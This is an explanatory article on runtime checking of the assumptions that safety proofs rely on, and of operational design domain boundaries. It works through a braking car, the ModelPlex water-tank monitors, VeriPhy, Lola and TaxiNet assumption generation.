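# Runtime checking of verification assumptions and operational design domain boundaries

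## What a safety proof assumes and what a monitor checks

Runtime checking of verification assumptions means testing, while an autonomous system is running, whether the conditions its safety proof depends on still hold. Engineers who verify a self-driving car, a drone or an industrial controller prove a property such as "the vehicle never collides" about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. The proof applies to the real machine only if the model fits. For example, the brakes must be at least as strong as in the model, the camera software's error must stay within a stated limit, and the road must be of the expected kind. An assumption is any such condition on the environment, the physics or another component. The guarantee is the property proved under these assumptions. A monitor is a program that reads signals during operation and raises an alarm when an assumption appears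 to fail.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relation between proof and world in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The model is m, and x is the material engineers used at design time, such as training data. Ĝ is the guarantee they proved about m and x. The real system is w, its environment is e, and G is the same guarantee stated about w and e. Together, m, x, w and e make up u, and A is the assumption that relates them. Engineers can establish once, at design time, that m and x satisfy Ĝ. Whether u satisfies A can change from one minute to the next, and a monitor checks this.

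### A braking car, part by part

The example in this section is a car modeled as five parts: a camera; a perception network, which is a trained neural network that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle in the lane from each image; a planner that decides when to brake; a controller that works the pedals; and the vehicle itself. Each part has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. The numbers below are invented, but safety proofs contain this kind of arithmetic.

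| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Clean lens, steady power | A fresh image every 0.1 s |
| Perception network | Daylight, no fog | Estimated distance within 2 m of the true one |
| Planner | Estimate within 2 m, renewed every 0.1 s | Orders full braking to a standstill at the first estimate of 42 m or less |
| Controller | Planner's orders arrive at once | Speed never above 20 m/s; brakes at full force 0.2 s after the image |
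| Vehicle | Dry, clean road surface | Full braking slows the car by at least 6 m/s every second |

The planner's contract assumes exactly what the perception network guarantees. Linking the components' contracts in this way produces a compositional proof, which covers the whole system. Suppose one image yields an estimate just above 42 m, so the planner does not brake. The obstacle may be as near as 40 m. By the next image the car has covered up to 2 m more, which leaves 38 m. If that image triggers the brakes, they take 0.2 s to reach full force, and the car travels another 4 m in that time, which leaves 34 m. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m, so the car stops about 0.7 m from the obstacle.

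The calculation holds only if the obstacle stands still and is more than 44 m away when it first comes into view. Otherwise, the first estimate might come too late. Apart from the timing of the camera and brakes, which engineers can test on a bench, the result depends on three assumptions. The vehicle never collides if the network errs by at most 2 m (A1), the road allows braking at 6 m/s² (A2), and the obstacle stands still and first appears beyond 44 m (A3).

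*ScenicProver* (2025) builds a chain of this kind for an automatic emergency braking system, from contracts for perception, control and the vehicle's actuator up to a system contract called Keeps Distance. The control part includes a proof about the safety filter in Lean 4, a proof-checking language. The paper simply assumes that the speed reading is accurate, on the grounds that the car has an accurate speedometer.

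Perception is harder to verify than planning. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the contract for the perception component of a car at an intersection has one assumption, that visibility is not poor, and guarantees that the cars reported match the cars present. Engineers can prove a planner's contract from its code, but they have no comparable proof for a perception network because nobody has a formal description of what an obstacle looks like in an image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a learned component's contract as documentation of the conditions under which the component should work, such as sensor quality, weather and delay, rather than as a formal guarantee. This is why A1 is a premise of the whole proof above, since daylight and clear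 air make A1 likely but nobody has derived it from them.

### When a premise is false

The proof establishes an implication. If A2 is false, the implication is still true, but we can't use it to conclude whether the car will collide. Suppose the surface allows braking at only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car now needs 50 m to stop but has at most 40 m left when the brakes reach full force, so it hits the obstacle. At 15 m/s on the same surface, A2 is still false, but the car needs about 28 m and has at least 35 m, so it stops in time.

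The same logic applies inside each component. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a component satisfies its contract if each of its behaviours either meets the guarantee or violates the assumption. A planner that fails to brake because it received an estimate 5 m too long therefore still satisfies its contract. One false premise early in the chain can invalidate the collision guarantee even when every later component works correctly. Conclusions that don't depend on that premise still hold, so the car stays below 20 m/s whatever the network outputs. A fallback, meaning a simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over after an alarm, needs a proof that doesn't depend on the false premise either.

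### The kinds of assumption

Li and colleagues read 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels. The table pairs the kinds of assumptions that matter most for monitoring with their closest labels.

| Kind | In the braking example | Nearest label in the survey |
|---|---|---|
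| Initial state | The obstacle first appears beyond 44 m | State envelope |
| Dynamics | Full braking gives at least 6 m/s² | Physical dynamics; model validity |
| Sensor and perception error | The estimate is within 2 m | Sensing; perception |
| Behaviour of others | The obstacle stands still | Environment and agents |
| Data distribution | Images on the road come from the same source as the training images | None of its own |
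| Operating conditions | Daylight, no fog | Environment and agents |

More than half of the labels the survey assigned (53.8%) concern modelling, meaning how the authors simplified the system and whether the simplification is faithful. External constraints, such as other agents and faults, account for 19.0%, physical conditions for 18.7%, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. Safety is the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions make up a smaller share under safety than under feasibility or performance.

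The survey may understate how often proofs depend on perception, because it counts only the assumptions that authors write down. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad label for abstraction may include assumptions about sensing, and that their sample probably under-represents work on perception. Unstated assumptions are still a practical problem, because an engineer cannot build a monitor for a condition that no one has stated.

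One exception in the survey is a 2021 controller design by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, which is proved safe provided that at most k of any m successive measurements go missing. A counter can check that condition exactly. Checking the 2-metre bound in A1 directly would require the true distance, and a car that had it would not need the network. The central difficulty of monitoring perception, according to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, is that the ground truth, the actual state of the world, is not available during operation. A monitor must therefore rely on indirect evidence. It can compare the network's output with a second sensor, known physics or the outputs of a moment ago, or it can look inside the network for an unusual pattern of activity.

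### Four events that are easy to confuse

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's dictionary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle confined to one defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Cheng and colleagues observe, however, that developers of complex systems tend to write the ODD down incompletely and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected.

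An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. This definition is intuitive but imprecise. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The definition doesn't determine at which step the images became out-of-distribution.

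They propose a different target, the model scope: the set of inputs on which a particular model gives acceptable answers. For a classifier f they write it as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. For the braking car, an acceptable answer would be a distance within 2 m and a correct label for the obstacle. A second network trained on the same images would have a different scope. (The term is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of model scope when the features that the network relies on are absent from its internal representation, whether or not the answer is right.)

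Guérin and colleagues measured the difference between detecting unusual images and detecting a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the errors it would catch. The most favourable setting was the one where the unusual images showed kinds of object absent from training. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. When the unusual images instead had altered lighting or had been deliberately tampered with, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

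Suppose the ODD of the braking car is the country roads of one county, in dry, clear daylight, and suppose the network also outputs the type of obstacle. Each of the four events can then happen alone:

- A violated assumption. Spilled diesel has made the road slick, and full braking gives only 4 m/s². The road and the weather are within the ODD, the images look ordinary, and the network is right.
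- An exit from the ODD. The car crosses the county line onto a road just like the last one, of a kind well covered in training. A1, A2 and A3 all hold.
- An out-of-distribution input. A hay bale in pink plastic lies in the lane. No training image contained such a thing, and the network still identifies it as an obstacle of the right type and places it at 60 m when it is at 61.
- A wrong model output. In an ordinary image the network labels a parked van as a lorry. The distance is correct, and the proof uses only the distance.

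The four often coincide. A distance estimate that is off by 5 m is both a wrong output and a violation of A1, and fog can cause all four. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) draws the training distribution inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting data that represents the ODD, but notes that the definitions don't require the two to be related.

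### Alarms, and what to count them against

The case for monitoring contract assumptions goes back at least to *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). A developer can verify a component against its contract before release, but the assumption concerns an environment that nobody knows until the component is in use. The paper therefore uses verification before release to establish that the assumption implies the guarantee (A ⇒ G), and a monitor during operation to raise an alarm if the assumption fails (¬A ⇒ Alarm).

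Sokolsky and colleagues use a small test program that adds up the distance along a path of GPS points. The assumption is that each line of input contains one point with a time, a latitude and a longitude, that times never decrease, and that coordinates are in range. The monitor has access only to the values that the input library passes to the program. They wrote two versions of the program and violated the format in two different ways.

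The first version reads one number after another and ignores line breaks, so losing them changes nothing. But if a new sensor adds altitude to each point, this version reads the altitude as the next time stamp. The values soon fall out of order or out of range, and the monitor raises many alarms. The second version reads line by line, so extra altitudes don't affect it. Without line breaks, however, it reads only the first point and reports a wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm because every value it received was in order.

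A monitor's measured performance depends on the reference event, which is the event its alarms are scored against. The reference event can be a violated assumption, a wrong model output or a system failure.

| | Reference event has occurred or is about to | Reference event has not occurred and is not about to |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm, if it comes in time | False alarm |
| No alarm in time | Miss | Correct silence |

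For the first version of the program with the line breaks gone, the monitor's silence is a miss if the reference event is a format violation, but correct if it is a wrong distance. The slick road gives the opposite case, where an alarm at 15 m/s is correct if the reference event is a violation of A2, but false if it is a collision. A false-alarm rate therefore cannot be interpreted without its reference event, and two monitors scored against different events cannot be ranked by their rates.

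Later work monitors a wider range of assumptions. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, compare the failure rates assumed in a safety analysis with those observed in operation, and use contracts to identify which parts of the safety argument need revision when the two diverge. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies the approach to software agents built on language models. For instance, an agent that issues refunds may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the supervisor distinguishes a failure of that service from a breach by the agent. The contract remains open while neither is certain. Some assumptions remain open permanently because they are not monitorable, meaning that no finite sequence of observations could establish that they hold or that they have failed.

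A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. The detection delay is the time between the start of a violation and the alarm. Cheng and colleagues describe a perception module running at 10 images a second that loses sight of an object; until a monitor catches the error, the car keeps moving towards the object. At 20 m/s, the braking car travels 2 m between images, which is more than the 0.7 m margin in its proof. A monitor that waits for three suspicious images in a row will raise fewer false alarms than one that reacts to the first, but the car will have travelled 4 m further before the alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify, for every condition they monitor, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response, and the deadline for that response.

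## Deriving the monitor from the proof of a water tank controller

An engineer who decides by hand what a monitor should check can miss a condition, and the omission won't be visible in the finished monitor. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method, first published in 2014, that computes the checks from the verified model instead. Their running example is a water tank, which is about the easiest case because sensors and the controller can supply the water level, the flow and the time, the only quantities in the proof.

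### The tank and the property proved about it

The tank has a current level x and a maximum level m. A controller sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains, and it acts again after at most ε seconds. In the model, one round of operation has three steps:

1. The controller chooses a flow f. Any number will do, provided that −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
2. The controller resets a stopwatch, t := 0.
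3. The level changes at the rate f (in symbols, x′ = f) while the stopwatch runs. This step can end at any moment, and it must end before the level would become negative or t would exceed ε.

Mitsch and Platzer write these steps as a hybrid program, which combines computation with differential equations. The model doesn't specify how the controller picks f, so a proof about the model covers every controller that keeps f within the range.

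Write "tank" for one round and "tank∗" for any number of rounds in a row. The logic that Mitsch and Platzer use has two operators for talking about such programs, which Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains at length. [tank∗]P means that P is true after all runs of the program, and ⟨tank∗⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The proved property uses the first:

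(0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0) → [tank∗](0 ≤ x ≤ m)

If the level starts between empty and full, it stays in that range. The upper bound follows from the limit on the flow, because at the highest permitted rate, (m − x)/ε, the level rises by exactly m − x in ε seconds and so ends at m. The lower bound is a weaker result because it rests on an assumption in the model. The third step must end before the level becomes negative, since a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water.

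The proof also assumes that the controller keeps f within the range, that the level changes at exactly the commanded rate (so no valve sticks and no pipe leaks), and that the controller acts again within ε seconds.

### What to monitor

A monitor that checked only whether 0 ≤ x ≤ m would raise its alarm after the tank had already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer also reject monitoring the invariant, the condition that the proof shows every round preserves. For the tank, the invariant is the same formula, so it gives no earlier warning. In general, an invariant describes what stays true while the system behaves like the model, but it includes no test of whether the system does so.

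ModelPlex therefore compares two successive readings and tests whether some run of the model could have led from the first to the second. If the answer is yes at every step, the whole history is itself a run of the model, and the proof covers all runs. With x, f and t for the old values and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the new ones, the condition is:

⟨tank∗⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

A computer on board could hardly evaluate this formula in time, since it contains a loop, a free choice and a differential equation. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X removes them one by one before the system goes into operation:

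1. It replaces "any number of rounds" by "one round". The result is stricter than the original, but the monitor runs in every round anyway.
2. It turns the controller's free choice into "there is a number f", and the permitted range into a condition on that number.
3. It solves the differential equation. After T seconds the level is x + fT, so the condition becomes "there is a duration T after which the level is x⁺, and the level and the stopwatch stayed within their bounds throughout".
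4. It fills in the unknowns. The readings supply both f, which must equal f⁺, and T, which must equal t⁺. Because the level moves in a straight line, "throughout" reduces to the start and the end.

What remains is arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The prover is in effect attempting a proof that cannot succeed, because no formula of this kind is true for all readings. The monitor has to check the conditions that the prover cannot discharge in advance, using the actual readings. An engineer deriving these conditions by hand could easily get them wrong. Mitsch and Platzer point out that someone who sees t := 0 in the model might write the condition t⁺ = 0, although the stopwatch has been running since the reset, and that x ≥ 0 has to hold at both the start and the end of the step. The computationally heavy reasoning all happens before operation.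 During operation, the time needed to evaluate the formula grows only in proportion to its length.

### One check before the valve moves and one after

The first condition in the formula concerns the controller's decision, so the monitor can test it before the decision takes effect. The other conditions concern how the water level changed, and the monitor can test them only after the next reading. ModelPlex produces a separate monitor for each kind of test.

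If m = 10, ε = 0.5 and the reading is x = 9.8, the highest permitted flow is (10 − 9.8)/0.5 = 0.4. If the controller requests 0.7, the control check rejects the request, and a fallback that the proof covers, such as draining the tank, takes over. The tank has not overflowed at this point. A flow of 0.7 would raise the level to 10.15 after the full half second, but to only 9.94 after 0.2 seconds, when the controller might already act again. The rejection is therefore a correct alarm if the reference event is a decision outside the proved range, but it may be a false one if the reference event is an overflow.

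Suppose the controller commands 0.2 instead. The check passes, and the model predicts a level of 9.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 9.9 half a second later. If the sensor then reads 9.95, no run of the model can produce this step, and the second monitor raises an alarm. Here the reference event is a departure from the model. The cause could be a valve that let in too much water, rain falling into the tank, or a sensor error, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The tank has not overflowed, but the proof no longer rules out an overflow.

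The correctness theorem for this second monitor, which checks the complete formula, guarantees that the latest state is safe if the safety property has been proved, the first state satisfies the starting condition, and every pair of successive states satisfies the monitor's formula. That state also satisfies the invariant, so the next round starts from a state that the proof covers. Quantities outside the model, such as water temperature, may change freely.

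The theorem applies to the moments when the monitor takes readings. Readings of 9.8 and 9.9 half a second apart fit the model even if a surge took the level to 10.1 in between. No monitor that works from samples can rule this out without an assumption about how far the real system may deviate from the model between readings, and Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible if the deviation is unbounded. Given a bound, ModelPlex derives a third monitor, which checks before each action whether any deviation within the bound could make the next round unsafe. If the true rate can exceed the commanded one by 0.1, the highest safe flow at a level of 9.8 drops from 0.4 to 0.3. A flow of 0.35 would pass the ordinary control check but fail this one, because the level could reach 10.025.

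Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a control period of 2 seconds, using the control check and the check on the complete model. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow. The control check caught this before the valve moved, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the level rose 0.05 per second faster than commanded. The control check couldn't detect this because the command was fine. The check on the complete model raised an alarm at the next reading, at 14 seconds, when the excess had reached 0.1. The fallback still kept the tank safe, but only because the disturbance was small.

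### Tolerances

An exact model is useless with a real sensor. If the true level is 9.9 and the sensor shows 9.901, the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is false and the monitor raises an alarm, so almost every step would end in the fallback.

The remedy is to put the expected errors into the model, prove safety again, and derive the monitor from the new proof. In the 2016 paper, the sensor may be off by u, the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction c, and the actual inflow may be up to d times the commanded one. The highest permitted flow becomes (m − x̂ − u)(1 − c)/(dε), where x̂ is the measured level. With a sensor error of 0.05 and no other disturbance, the limit at a reading of 9.8 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the valve can also deliver 10% more than commanded, the limit falls to about 0.27.

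The correctness theorem requires the monitor to read every variable that the model changes, including the true water level, which a noisy sensor doesn't supply. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, relax this requirement so that the monitor only has to check whether some true level would explain the readings.

The earlier example had readings of 9.8 and 9.95 with a flow of 0.2 in between. If the sensor errs by at most 0.05, the first true level was between 9.75 and 9.85, so the model predicts a second level between 9.85 and 9.95. The second reading puts it between 9.90 and 10.00. These ranges overlap, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the sensor is accurate to 0.02, the predicted range is 9.88 to 9.92 and the range from the second reading is 9.93 to 9.97. These do not overlap, so the monitor raises an alarm for the same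 two readings.

A tolerance for actuator disturbance works the same way. If the sensor is exact but the true flow may differ from the commanded flow by 0.1, the level can end anywhere from 9.85 to 9.95, and the reading is just within that range. Each tolerance also changes what counts as a violation. A valve that always lets in 0.3 when the controller commands 0.2 violates the exact model but complies with the model with disturbance.

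The new theorem holds only if the controller is cautious enough that, after every round, all levels compatible with the new reading are still safe. For the tank with a sensor error of 0.05, the controller must therefore subtract the error from its margin three times. The true level may be 0.05 above the present reading, the next reading may be 0.05 above the true level by then, and the levels compatible with that reading extend another 0.05 above it. At a reading of 9.8, this leaves only 0.05 of the remaining 0.2 for water, and the flow limit falls to 0.1. By this standard, the controller in the example should not have been allowed a flow of 0.2.

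Comparing readings in pairs has another weakness, which is slow drift. Suppose the valves are shut and the sensor, again accurate to 0.05, reads 9.50, then 9.58, then 9.66. Each step is within the 0.10 that two opposite sensor errors could produce, so the pairwise monitor raises no alarm. But no constant level explains all three readings. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a second version, which carries forward the range of levels that the history still permits. The first reading permits 9.45 to 9.55, and the second narrows this to between 9.53 and 9.55. The third requires at least 9.61, which leaves nothing, and the monitor raises an alarm. It has to store only two numbers, the ends of the range, rather than the whole history. (The same paper proves when a fallback can restore safety after an alarm.)

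### Size and accuracy of the monitors

The 2016 evaluation derived monitors for five systems that earlier work had already proved safe. The table gives the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each control check. The older version of the prover spread the conditions over many branches of a proof, and an outside program then had to simplify the result. KeYmaera X keeps the conditions together and produces both the monitor and a proof that it is correct.

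| System | Control check, older prover | Control check, KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 |
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 121 | 108 |
| Speed limit control for cars | 2,452 | 163 |
| European train control | 153 | not reported |

A modern processor can evaluate a few hundred operators in negligible time. The monitors that also cover the physics are larger. Those from the older prover had 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for the speed limit system. KeYmaera X could at that time produce such a monitor only for the tank, with 58 operators. Actuator disturbance and sensor error also make monitors larger. In the 2018 paper, the tank's monitor grows from 19 operators to 30 with actuator disturbance and to 100 with sensor error. The robot's monitor with sensor error has 10,980 operators and took about half an hour to derive.

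The 2016 paper gives no error rates. For the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer simulated three of their systems, injected random actuator disturbances, and used the recorded disturbances as ground truth. They therefore scored the monitors on detecting violated assumptions about the actuator, whether or not any harm followed. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps on which the tank's monitor raised no alarm were free of violations, and it raised no alarm on 93% of the violation-free steps (a false alarm rate of about 7%). For train control, the two figures were 100% and 98%. On a model of two aircraft avoiding each other, one of the scores fell to 0.81, though from only five runs of 15 steps each.

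These rates come from simulations built so that the sensor error stays within its stated bound. They are weak evidence about a real tank, where the bound is itself an assumption. The missed violations in the tank simulations don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees safety but not the detection of every disturbance. A disturbance smaller than the sensor error can presumably go undetected because the error masks it.

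### From formula to machine code

A proved formula can still fail when it is implemented, because processors round numbers and compilers contain bugs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that turns a ModelPlex monitor into an executable program, with a proof for each step. The program wraps around an unverified controller, passes on its decisions when they satisfy the control check, and substitutes the fallback when they don't. Any controller can be used, and Platzer describes using such wrappers around reinforcement learning, where a program learns its behaviour by trial and error.

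VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers that is certain to contain it. A comparison between two intervals can be true, false or unknown, and the program treats unknown as a failed check. Rounding can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot cause the monitor to miss a violation. CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, then produces the machine code.

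Bohrer and colleagues also relaxed the check on the physics. In their example, a robot drives towards an obstacle at speed v. An exact check would require the distance d to shrink by precisely v times the elapsed time, but the safety proof requires only that enough distance remmains for the rest of the control period, so the monitor tests d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺). The 2018 extension of ModelPlex uses the same idea for curved flight paths, whose equations have no solution that the prover could turn into simple arithmetic.

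For the tank, the relaxed check would be m − x⁺ ≥ f(ε − t⁺). The reading of 9.95 at the end of the half second passes because the level is still below 10. This monitor would raise fewer alarms than the exact one, but it would also not flag a valve that lets in 50% more water than commanded. The lack of an alarm is a miss if the reference event is a faulty valve, but correct if the reference event is leaving the region in which the proof guarantees safety.

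The team tested the program on a small commercial robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s, a control cycle of about 200 milliseconds, and a distance sensor that could be off by 3 cm. They gave it a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The team reports that false alarms were not excessive but gives no rate.

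The guarantee depends on several pieces of software that the chain doesn't verify, including the solver for real arithmetic and the drivers that read the sensors. The proof about the compiled program also assumes that sensor readings are exact. The guarantee covers only failures of the control check. If the physics check fails, the program leaves its control loop and runs whatever recovery code the user has supplied, with no proof that this code will succeed.

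### Proving the monitor's own logic

Monitors for aircraft often must choose among several responses, and a wrong choice can be as dangerous as a missed alarm. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, addresses this problem in Lola, a language in which engineers describe a monitor as a set of data streams computed from other streams. In one example, the monitor selects a recovery for an unmanned aircraft: braking during take-off, a parachute in flight, or another attempt at landing. The engineer adds an assertion that the monitor never orders two of these at once. The engineer also states assumptions under which the assertion should hold, such as that the aircraft is never in landing mode while outside its permitted area. An automatic solver then proves that the assumptions imply the assertion.

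The proof covers the assertions only while the assumptions hold, so the monitor also tests the assumptions in flight and uses the result to activate checks of the assertions. As in ModelPlex, the proof is made beforehand and the checks run during operation. But the engineer has to supply the assumptions, whereas ModelPlex computes its conditions from a model. Baumeister and colleagues also prove a different kind of property, that the monitor's outputs are consistent with one another, and their proof contains no equations for how the aircraft moves.

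### Where the method stops

ModelPlex can derive a monitor only from a model written in symbols, because every step of the derivation rewrites a formula. Each formula must describe either a choice with a stated range or a differential equation that has a solution or at least a provable invariant. Engineers could write such formulas for the planner and the brakes of the car in the previous section, but nobody has one for its camera network.

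Such a model could still treat the network's output as a sensor reading with an error of at most 2 m, which is assumption A1. The derived monitor would then detect some failures. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m between images, so two successive estimates of the distance to a stationary obstacle can differ by at most 6 m. If the estimate drops from 60 m to 50 m, either A1 is false or the obstacle is moving. However, the monitor would miss a network that always reports 5 m too much, because the estimates would still shrink by the correct 2 m per image. The 2018 theorems assume a bound on the sensor's error, and for a camera this is the assumption most in doubt.

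## Which assumptions a single run of a taxiing aircraft can refute

Engineers can calculate what the rest of a system needs from a camera network, even though nobody can write down formulas for the network itself. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental aircraft that taxis by camera. A network called TaxiNet takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's offset (its distance from the centreline in metres) and heading (its angle to the centreline in degrees). A controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture, so the system runs in a closed loop where its outputs change its next inputs. The guarantee is that the offset stays within 8 m and the heading within 35 degrees on either side of the centreline.

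### Removing the network from the proof

Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system into two halves. One contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, and the other contains the camera and the network. The first half is simple enough for model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach. To make the model finite, they divided the offset and the heading into bands. In the coarsest version, as Păsăreanu and colleagues define it, the centre band extends 2.7 m to each side of the line, and the heading counts as straight up to about 11.7 degrees. The controller then has nine possible inputs and three commands:

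| Estimated offset | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left band | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre band | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right band | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

In the model, an aircraft that turns from a straight heading moves one band over in the direction of the turn and ends up pointing that way. The opposite turn then straightens it. If it instead continues without turning, it moves another band over, and if it turns further in the same direction, its heading exceeds 35 degrees.

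With perfect estimates, the model checker found no way to violate either limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues then assumed the worst, that the network may output anything at any time, and computed the weakest assumption. This is the least restrictive condition on the network that still keeps the aircraft within its limits. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It combines the controller and the aircraft's motion, and marks every state outside the limits as an error.
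2. It hides all signals except those that the assumption is allowed to mention.
3. It works backwards from the errors and also marks any state from which no choice of outputs can prevent one.
4. It merges histories that look identical in the remaining signals. If one of the merged states is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
5. It deletes the errors. What remains is a diagram of the permitted sequences.

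### What the monitor reads

The signals chosen in step 2 determine whether the assumption can be checked at run time, and Păsăreanu and colleagues chose them in two ways. Their first version uses both the true state and the estimate. For instance, when the aircraft is in the right band and points right, the controller must turn left. Three estimates lead to that command: right band and heading right, right band and heading straight, or centre band and heading right. Only the first is correct, but the other two are harmless because they produce the same command. Developers can test a network against such rules on labelled images, but a taxiing aircraft can't check them because they require the ground truth.

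The second version mentions only the network's outputs and is the one proposed as a runtime monitor. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre band with a straight heading, and the network wrongly places it in the left band. The controller turns right, and the aircraft enters the right band, pointing right. The monitor now permits only the three estimates that produce a left turn. If the network instead outputs "centre band, straight", the monitor raises an alarm before the controller can act on it. In the model, going straight from here would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

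The monitor can do this without reading the position because the outputs determine the commands, which determine the position if the starting state is known. Its diagram has seven states, one for each combination of band and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The aircraft can never be in the left band pointing right or in the right band pointing left. With 101 offset bands instead of three, the diagram has 301 states, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

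This monitor raises an alarm exactly when a command would take the modelled aircraft outside its limits, and never when the estimate is correct. For a real aircraft, these results depend on the starting state and the motion model, neither of which the monitor checks. If the network's output freezes at "centre band, straight", it satisfies the assumption forever, because the modelled aircraft stays on the line when the controller steers it straight. A real aircraft in a crosswind could drift off the taxiway without an alarm. ModelPlex could derive a check on the motion, but that check would need position readings, which here come from the network.

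The starting state matters just as much. Suppose the aircraft points straight but could be in any of the three bands. Turning left is an error in the left band, and turning right is an error in the right band. Step 4 therefore forbids both turns, and the monitor would raise an alarm at the first estimate that calls for either. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding signals can only make the assumption stricter or leave it unchanged, and note that sometimes no permitted behaviour remains.

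### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

To find out how restrictive the monitor is, the team ran the network on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and counted how often it confused one band with another. They put these frequencies into PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The published code gives the following figures for one network:

| True state | Correct estimate | Most common error |
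|---|---|---|
| Offset: left band | 31.9% | Centre, 68.1% |
| Offset: centre band | 96.2% | Right, 3.6% |
| Offset: right band | 60.2% | Centre, 39.8% |
| Heading: left | 95.7% | Straight, 4.3% |
| Heading: straight | 67.5% | Left, 30.4% |
| Heading: right | 51.6% | Straight, 37.7% |

The first two steps can be calculated by hand from these frequencies. About 29% of the time, an aircraft that starts on the centreline with a straight heading gets an estimate that makes it turn right. Once it is in the right-hand band and pointing right, about 26% of estimates fail to produce the left turn it needs. Including the much rarer errors to the other side, the monitor has about an 8% chance of raising an alarm at the second image. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that as runs get longer, the probability of an alarm tends towards 1 for both networks they tried, though much more slowly for the more accurate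 one. In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu describes the monitor as safe but notes that it prevents the system from operating.

The figures apply to a model in which one command moves the aircraft by a whole band and errors on successive images are independent. A real skid mark or shadow would probably affect several images in a row. The paper reports no alarm rate from simulated or real taxiing, so it doesn't show how many alarms would be false if an alarm counted as correct only when the aircraft actually left the taxiway.

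### What a finite run can decide

One forbidden output is enough to refute the computed assumption. Other assumptions about the same aircraft can't be refuted this way, for reasons explained by the theory of monitorability. The theory treats a run as an infinite sequence of observations, but the monitor has observed only a finite beginning. It can give a positive verdict only once every possible continuation satisfies the property, and a negative verdict only once every possible continuation violates it. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) uses a definition that goes back to Pnueli and Zaks (2006), under which a property is monitorable if every finite beginning has some finite continuation that allows a verdict.

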